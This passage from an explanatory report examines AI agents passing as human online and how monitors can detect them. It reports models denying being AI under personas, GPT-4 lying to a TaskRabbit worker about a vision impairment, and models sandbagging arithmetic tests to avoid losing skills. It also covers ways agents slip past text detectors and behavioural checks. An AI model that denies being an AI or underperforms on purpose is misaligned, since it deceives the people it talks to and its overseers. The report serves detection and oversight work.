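Models can also leave out that they are AI without being told to. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models that anyone can download four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The questions gave the models a chance to say they were AI but did not ask directly. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of their answers when they were given no role or the role of an AI assistant, but in 36.2% when they were given the role of a human professional.

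The rate was 60.1% for models in the role of a financial advisor, 34.3% for a small business owner, 26.5% for a classical musician and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models not only failed to say they were AI but also described attending medical school and completing a surgical residency.

The role descriptions encouraged such answers. The one for the neurosurgeon included 25 years of experience, so a model that described its real training would have contradicted its instructions. Diep used only one description for each role, so the differences between roles may come from the wording as much as from the profession.

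A second experiment suggests that the models could have played the role and still admitted to being AI. Diep added a sentence to the neurosurgeon's description telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. The rate at which models acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. Many models apparently interpreted the role as ruling out any mention of AI until the instructions specifically allowed it. An operator who only wants an agent to sound like an expert may therefore get one that poses as a person.

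### Denying it when someone asks

An agent's silence about being an AI would matter less if people asked and it answered truthfully, but many people don't ask. In *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute showed 784 people in 49 countries conversations with a partner who might be an AI, and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies contained a direct question about whether the partner was an AI, and 37% contained no explicit attempt to find out.

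The researchers then put direct questions of this kind to 17 text models in five languages. Each model played a range of roles, including a bank's customer service representative and an AI companion, and the role descriptions gave no instructions about admitting to being an AI. These are the estimated rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Admitted being AI |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.3% |
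| GPT-5.1 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.5% |
| Grok 4 | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% |
| Mistral Large | 7.8% |

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both from OpenAI, suggests that a developer's training decisions can greatly affect how often a model admits being AI. General ability doesn't seem to determine this, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4.6, admitted it more often.

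A model that doesn't admit to being AI may have dodged the question rather than lied. Of all the responses *RealityTest* graded, 35.0% explicitly claimed to be human and 20.3% were evasive. These totals may include runs in which the researchers told the model to hide that it was AI, so the 35.0% can't be taken as the rate of unprompted lying.

How often a model admitted being AI also depended on the situation. Text models did so 72% of the time when their role was to collect information and 61% of the time as companions, but only 28% in social media scenarios, 23% in financial scams and 17% in dating. The models hid being AI most often where deceiving the other person would benefit whoever deployed them, although the instructions never mentioned disclosure. They may have inferred what the operator wanted, or they may have stayed in character, since someone on a dating site is normally a person.

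In text conversations, the wording of the question explained more of the variation in whether models admitted being AI (about 26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted it only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Conversation length had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might be more honest in one scenario and less honest in another.

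### What changes when someone gives the order

Orders to hide make a much larger difference. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, had earlier tested six text models with 20 ways of asking whether they were AI. Their simplest roles consisted of little more than a name, sex and age. *RealityTest* repeated the comparison with the three text models and three speech models that had done best in its main test. The table shows how often models admitted being AI:

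| Instructions | Gausen and colleagues | *RealityTest*, best six models |
|---|---|---|
| No human role | Near 100% for most models | 75 to 91% |
| Role, nothing about hiding | Under 50% for most models | 52 to 78% |
| Order not to admit being AI | Under 1.5% for every model | 3 to 27% |

Gausen and colleagues also added a requirement to disclose being AI when asked. The models still usually followed the order to hide it, and told the truth less than 25% of the time.

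*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, also found that three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, followed instructions to maintain a human persona. The researchers asked each model five questions 20 times, including "Are you a bot?" and a demand to admit the truth because deceiving people is unethical. None of the models ever admitted being AI.

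How far a role counts as an instruction to claim to be human is debatable. Someone who tells a model that it is a 20-year-old woman called Jane has described a human, and may well want it to answer as one. The bank role in *RealityTest* is different because an AI can really be a bank's customer service representative, so a model that claims to be human in that role is telling a lie the role doesn't require.

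Gausen and colleagues argue that even Jane should tell the truth when someone asks directly. In their view, a model can truthfully say that it is a maths tutor, or play someone's girlfriend, because it can perform those roles. It can't perform being human in the same sense, so the question "Are you a human?" calls for a factual answer. They argue that this needn't spoil role-play, because users who want to stay immersed can choose not to ask.

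### The companies' own rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, takes a similar position. The January 2026 version says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. An operator may give Claude another name and personality but may not override this rule.

Claude has not always followed the rule against denying that it is an AI. In *RealityTest*, a single sentence telling Claude Opus 4.6 to hide that it was an AI reduced how often it admitted this from nearly 90% to below 5%. Some of its other answers may have been evasions, which the rule doesn't clearly forbid.

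In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed the assistant's identity among the facts that are "typically appropriate to share with the end user". If a user asked about confidential instructions, the model was to "refuse rather than lie", except as a last resort. The passage on identity allows a model to say what it is but doesn't require it to. It also mentions the model family and knowledge cutoff, so it may be more about which assistant the user is talking to than whether the user is talking to an AI.

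OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, publishing a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A false claim to be human would seem to fail that standard. The revision may change little in practice, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the reorganised version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar overall.

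### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known lie of this kind predates all of these rules. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. GPT-4 tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made it hard to see the images.

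When the testers asked GPT-4 to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, so GPT-4 acted less independently than retellings often suggest, but it came up with the excuse itself.

GPT-4 told this lie in correct English, and it didn't feign ignorance, since it did need help with the puzzle. Like the programmers of Eugene Goostman, it explained a machine's weakness by giving a reason that could apply to a person.

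### Changing the writing

The disclosure studies recorded whether models admitted being AI, but not whether they changed their style to avoid the question. They therefore don't show whether a model would, without being told to, write worse to hide that it is AI.

Some of the answers combine evasion with a casual style. When asked about its identity, one model in Gausen and colleagues' study wrote, "Okay, so like... am I a human? That's kinda deep for me." But some of the study's role descriptions specified how the character talked, and some told the model to hide that it was an AI. The slang may have been part of the role, so it can't count as a disguise the model chose.

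The nearest evidence comes from sandbagging, when a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. The model feigns ignorance, but to hide what it can do rather than the fact that it is an AI. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave six models multiplication problems. Before answering, each model came across a document about the test. One version gave the model a reason to do well, and the other warned that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%.

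Three of the six models did significantly worse after reading the warning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, o1's from 82% to 62% and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 20%. Nobody had told them to answer incorrectly, but the idea was easy to find because the document stated both the score to avoid and the penalty for reaching it. In the main version, the researchers had also given the models a goal that would be harder to achieve if they lost their ability to do arithmetic, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed without such a goal.

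Getting sums wrong is much easier than passing as human, because any wrong answer lowers a score, while Turing's machine had to choose a mistake that a person might make. An online agent would also have to notice, without being told, that being recognised as an AI could hinder its task. Even when models knew they had to seem human, as in the American Turing tests, they were poor at working out how.

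A direct test would give agents an ordinary task on a forum that removes posts by AI, without assigning them a persona or telling them to hide that they are AI. If their spelling got worse or they claimed ignorance only when they knew about the forum's rule, they would be disguising themselves on their own initiative.

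## What a monitor of online agents can rely on

Before removing a post that a detector has flagged, a forum moderator needs to know how likely it is that an AI wrote the post. That depends on the forum as well as on the detector, even with the best detectors, which seem almost perfect. Pangram and GPTZero labelled none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages as AI.

A detector that makes no mistakes in 495 passages may still make some in the next 10,000. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no mistakes in 495 passages is (1 − f)^495. This falls to 5% when f is about 0.6%, so Epoch's result is compatible with any rate up to roughly that. (The limit may be somewhat higher, because each author supplied five passages and these aren't fully independent.)

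Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts and catches 90% of AI texts, about what Pangram and GPTZero achieved against style imitation. If AI wrote 500 of 10,000 posts, the detector catches 450 of them and wrongly flags 57 of the other 9,500. About 89% of the flagged posts are then AI. If AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000, the detector catches 90 and wrongly flags about 59, so only 60% of the flagged posts are AI. In general, the share is

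b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all texts that AI wrote, known as the base rate, and d is the share of AI texts that the detector catches. The second column below uses the rates from this example, and the third uses Originality.ai's results in Epoch's test:

| Share of all texts that are AI | Flagged texts that are AI (f = 0.6%, d = 90%) | Flagged texts that are AI (f = 3.8%, d = 82%) |
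|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 18% |
| 5% | 89% | 53% |
| 24% | 98% | 87% |

The 0.6% figure is pessimistic. If the true false-positive rate were 0.05%, about 95% of flagged texts would be AI-written even if only 1% of all texts were. But a moderator can't assume the lower rate without testing the detector on many more human posts, preferably from the same forum.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 24% in the table. It estimates that about 24% of pages on the open web contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, ranging from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least. The estimate includes pages that don't involve disguised agents, such as the home page of a dog-walking business that had a chatbot tidy the text. The share of posts on a given forum that come from agents posing as people could be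 far lower, and is usually unknown.

Counting flags gives a poor estimate of the base rate when AI text is rare. In the example with 100 AI posts, the detector flags about 149 posts. A moderator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting f from the share of flagged posts and dividing the result by d − f. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, in which the error rates vary with language, type of site and length of text.

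### Checking the same account again

A monitor can usually see many posts by the same account. This makes it more dangerous to act on a single flag, because a person who writes 100 posts has 100 chances of being falsely flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.6%, a forum that banned people at the first flag would ban about 45% of the human members who write 100 posts (1 − 0.994^100).

Counting an account's flags works much better. In 100 posts, a person would get fewer than one flag on average, while an agent that the detector catches 90% of the time would get about 90. An agent that evaded the detector half the time would still stand out, with about 50 flags.

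These calculations assume that errors are independent from post to post. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same writers. In the 2023 study of essays by non-native English speakers, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. A detector may repeatedly flag someone whose normal style resembles AI writing, and the extra flags would then be no more reliable than the first.

Agents can also evade a detector repeatedly. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientific writing. At that rate, if misses are independent, it would miss five in a row about 1 time in 40. A detector that missed 10% of AI texts would do so 1 time in 100,000.

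An average miss rate can hide this difference. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of the texts by four-fifths of agents and 48% of the texts by the rest. Its average miss rate is 10%, but about 1 agent in 200 gets five texts past it, rather than the 1 in 100,000 expected if every agent had a 10% miss rate. Nearly all of those agents are in the hard-to-detect group. Five clean results are therefore weaker evidence that an account is human than the average suggests, and a sixth check with the same detector adds little.

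The 48% comes from only 33 texts in a genre that few forum agents write. Pangram missed just 4% of the imitated blog posts. A monitor would need the miss rate for the kind of writing it checks, including deliberately careless comments. No one has published a miss rate for current commercial detectors on such comments.

### Posts too short to judge

Epoch's passages were all about 500 words long, but many posts are too short for a detector to process. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used version 3 of Pangram on American candidates' websites, emails and posts on X. They had to leave out every text under the detector's minimum of 70 tokens (roughly 50 English words). Visokay and colleagues excluded web pages with less than 500 characters of main text.

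The reply about freezing rice has about twenty words, and messages in the American Turing tests could have at most 300 characters. A detector with these limits would give no verdict on either. "No verdict" doesn't mean "human", but a screening system that only displays flags would show a moderator the same thing for both.

A monitor could join an account's comments into one longer text, for example by combining twenty 25-word replies into 500 words. But fragments about different subjects don't resemble the continuous prose on which Epoch measured the error rates, so the monitor would have to measure them again on joined comments from both people and agents.

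### Evidence outside the writing

Misspellings and feigned ignorance affect only what an account writes. A monitor may have access to other evidence, though some of it exists only if others cooperate:

| Signal | What it can show | Whose help the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, clicking and timing | Software is operating the page | None, if the monitor runs the site |
| Account history and coordination | An account behaves oddly over time, or several accounts have the same controller | None, if the monitor runs the site |
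| Watermark | A particular developer's model chose many of the words | The model's developer |
| Signed agent identity | A known agent sent the request | The agent's developer and usually its operator |
| Proof of personhood | A real person obtained the account's credential | The account holder and whoever issues the credential |

### Typing, clicking and timing

A website can record how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a site that records this and had seven AI agents and 56 students use it to book flights, shop and post in a forum. The students paused longer and less evenly between keys than any of the agents, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Some agents pasted their text or filled in a box without pressing any keys. Others typed with only a few thousandths of a second between keys.

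A classifier trained on this behaviour distinguished the students from the agents, and the agents from one another, with an F1 score of 0.9994 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of verdicts that are right with the share of cases found. A classifier that used only browser properties, such as screen size and installed fonts, scored 0.82, largely because some agents' browsers looked identical. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, blocked only one of the seven agents.

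How an agent types seems to depend mostly on the software that connects the model to the browser. In the forum task, the researchers told the agents to type key by key instead of pasting. Only Claude changed its method, and it then typed with less than a thousandth of a second between keys. So even if a model chooses a convincing misspelling, its software may type it faster than a person could. Corrections are less revealing, since two of the agents pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, apparently for reasons other than typing mistakes.

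A second experiment tested agents whose mouse movements looked more human. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of four detectors trained to sort visitors into humans and traditional bots misclassified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. The detectors that the researchers retrained with a third category for AI agents caught every session, even those that replayed real people's mouse movements. The automation software did not produce some of the low-level signals that a physical mouse produces.

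The perfect score may be partly due to the choice of data. The people were solving CAPTCHAs while the agents did ordinary web tasks, so a classifier could partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. All the agent sessions also used the same model and the same kind of automation software. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they detected traces of the software, not of a model's reasoning. An agent that operated a browser differently might not leave those traces. In the survey study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent whose designer knew the tests passed the typing check every time.

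Adding random pauses to an agent's actions may not protect it for long. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified which of 14 models was driving an agent from its actions and their timing, with F1 scores of up to 96%. Random delays made their classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. Its accuracy also fell to near chance when the same models ran on different agent software, until the researchers trained it on sessions from both kinds of software. These results apply to visitors already known to be agents, so they don't show how well delays would help an agent pass as a person.

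Only a site's owner can collect interaction data, and even the owner learns little if a person retypes an agent's text. Recording everyone's keystrokes and mouse movements is also intrusive, and Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile site could use such data to identify the model behind someone's agent and choose an attack that works on it.

### Account history and coordination

An agent that seems human during one visit may look strange over several weeks. The host platform can see when it is active, how quickly it replies, and whether it shares a network connection, phrases or targets with other accounts. Readers can sometimes check an account's posting history too. Someone who mentions working nights as a nurse in one thread and running a roofing firm in another is probably making up at least one of those jobs.

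In the Zurich experiment, Reddit's filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts, none of which users had flagged. It isn't clear whether the filters relied on account history or coordination, so the experiment doesn't show how well either kind of evidence works.

Coordination shows that accounts have the same controller, but not that the controller uses AI. A marketing agency whose staff praise a client's products from twenty accounts could look much the same as an AI running those accounts. Coordination also can't reveal an agent that uses only one account. An account's history takes time to build up, so an agent may do its work before the pattern becomes clear. Genuine newcomers, meanwhile, look suspicious because they have no history.

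### Watermarks

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains how the company hides a watermark in a model's choice of words, using a method based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". It normally picks one using a random number, but with the watermark it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

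Suppose a text has ten places where either of two words would do equally well. Claude's text would match the key in all ten. Another writer would match each one by luck half the time, and all ten only once in 1,024 texts. With only two such places, one human text in four would match completely. Real word choices are rarely this evenly balanced, so a real detector needs more of them.

A watermark should survive deliberately bad writing better than other evidence in the text. If Claude writes "yeah i do it all the time", it still chooses among possible words, and the watermarking key can determine those choices in any style. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the mark completely. A twenty-word reply may contain too few word choices for the mark to be detectable. The method also works less well on factual passages, where often only one word is right, and a complete rewrite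 removes the mark.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that now carry the watermark, including older ones on which it may be less reliable. But most forum moderators can't check for it, because access to the detector is limited to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that must verify their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access.

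Each developer has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from any other company's model. Finding no watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. An operator can also run a downloadable model that has no watermark, and someone who wants an agent to pass as human has good reason to do so.

Finding a mark doesn't prove that an agent wrote the text either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark if Claude had cleaned up, translated or formatted it. Anthropic's explanation suggests this is unlikely for light proofreading, since nearly all the words would still be the person's. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a translated text carries the mark even when all the ideas are human.

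### Agents that identify themselves

An agent can also identify itself to a website. Under Web Bot Auth, its developer holds a secret key, which the agent uses to sign part of each request. The website checks the signature against a matching public key. Any program can claim to be a particular agent or an ordinary browser, but an impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cloudflare's Signed Agents programme uses these signatures to let websites decide how to treat declared agents.

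Signatures provide good evidence only about the agents that use them. Wang and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary, so malicious operators can leave the signature out. A website can't treat every unsigned visitor as a disguised agent, because people don't sign their requests either.

Signed identity can still make monitoring easier. If a site permits declared agents, for example through labelled accounts, operators have less reason to disguise their agents, and moderators can focus on undeclared accounts. This depends on sites treating declared agents reasonably well, since operators have a reason not to sign if a forum bans declared agents outright.

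### Proof of personhood

A platform can ask people to prove that they are people instead of looking for agents. In a proof-of-personhood scheme, an issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already obtained a credential, then gives them one to show to websites. The issuer might examine an identity document, meet the person or scan a physical feature such as the iris. With suitable cryptography, a website can confirm that the credential is valid without learning the holder's name, and two websites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

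Requiring credentials under a strict rule of one account per person would do most to limit large numbers of fake accounts. The Zurich team ran 34 accounts, so it would have needed 34 people willing to lend their credentials. An operator with a single agent could use their own credential.

A credential shows that a person obtained it, but not who is writing now. The holder can give the account to an agent or paste in a chatbot's answers. Many people who take surveys already seem to get help from chatbots, and checking that they are real people doesn't prevent this.

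The checks also burden honest users. Some lack identity documents, and others depend on anonymity, such as an employee describing misconduct or a person asking about abuse at home. Cryptography may hide a user's name from the forum, but the credential's issuer has usually seen an identity document or scanned a face or iris, and could lose that data or be forced to hand it over. If many sites required a credential, its issuer could effectively decide who may speak online.

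### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents and to bots on social media. An agent should disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will meet people, the agent should identify itself wherever meeting them is reasonably likely. It must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. A hidden watermark isn't enough, because the person can't see it.

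The duty doesn't apply when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this exception as covering only situations that leave almost no doubt. An agent that writes worse to seem human could hardly qualify. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, says that different companies' watermark detectors will have to work together from 2 February 2027.

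An agent that passes as human may fall outside these rules. The duty to inform people covers direct interaction, and the guidelines exclude AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. The Zurich researchers reviewed their comments before posting them, so a similar project might not have to disclose anything under this rule. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Developers who release only a model, not a complete AI system, under an open licence have no duty to mark its text, though the European Commission encourages them to.

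California's main bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only where the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. An agent that pretends to own a freezer to fit in on a cooking forum would probably be legal, unless it was also promoting a product. LegiScan's *CA AB410* records that a bill to amend the law passed the state Assembly 77 to 2 in 2025, then stalled in committee that August.

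The state has since added a rule for customer service chatbots. A law approved in September 2026 forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting these chatbots as human (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). The businesses must also disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

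Disclosure laws help a monitor mainly by making honest companies' agents identify themselves, and by giving platforms and prosecutors grounds to act against companies whose agents don't. They don't help it detect agents whose operators ignore the law. Their wider effect is uncertain. In American elections, Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in states with laws on AI in elections did not produce measurably less AI content overall than candidates elsewhere, and that campaigns often failed to disclose it. But most of those laws cover only materially deceptive content, so much of the undisclosed content was probably legal.

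### The cost of a wrong flag

A person wrongly flagged as an AI can lose an account, a survey payment or their reputation. The flag is hard to disprove, since few people can show how they wrote a comment. Some detectors have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language much more often than native speakers. Checks on typing may also misjudge people who dictate, use assistive software or write their posts elsewhere and paste them in.

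Requiring two different kinds of evidence greatly reduces false flags. In Zhang and colleagues' survey study, 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five checks for AI, while every commercial agent working alone failed at least one. If a monitor flagged only accounts that failed both a similar set of checks and a text detector with a 0.6% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 1 person in 7,000, assuming the errors were independent. If 1% of accounts were agents, about 98% of the flagged accounts would be agents, compared with 60% for the text detector alone. An agent that passed either test would not be flagged, including one built by an expert who knew the behavioural checks.

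The errors won't always be independent. Someone with limited English might write a comment in Polish, have Claude translate it and paste the result into a forum. The detector would flag the prose as AI-written, the typing check would flag the paste, and the watermark would be present. All three would be right about the text, but a moderator who concluded that the account belonged to an agent would be wrong.

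How a platform responds to a flag therefore matters as much as the error rate. Asking a member a question, limiting how often they can post or having a moderator read their history does little harm if the flag is false. A permanent ban does a lot of harm in that case, so it calls for stronger evidence and a way to appeal.

The same reasoning applies to identity checks. If 100 of a forum's 10,000 accounts belong to agents, checking every account means asking 9,900 people to prove who they are. Checking only the accounts whose posts the detector in the earlier example flags would reduce that to about 59 people, but it would fall disproportionately on people whose ordinary writing the detector often mistakes for AI.
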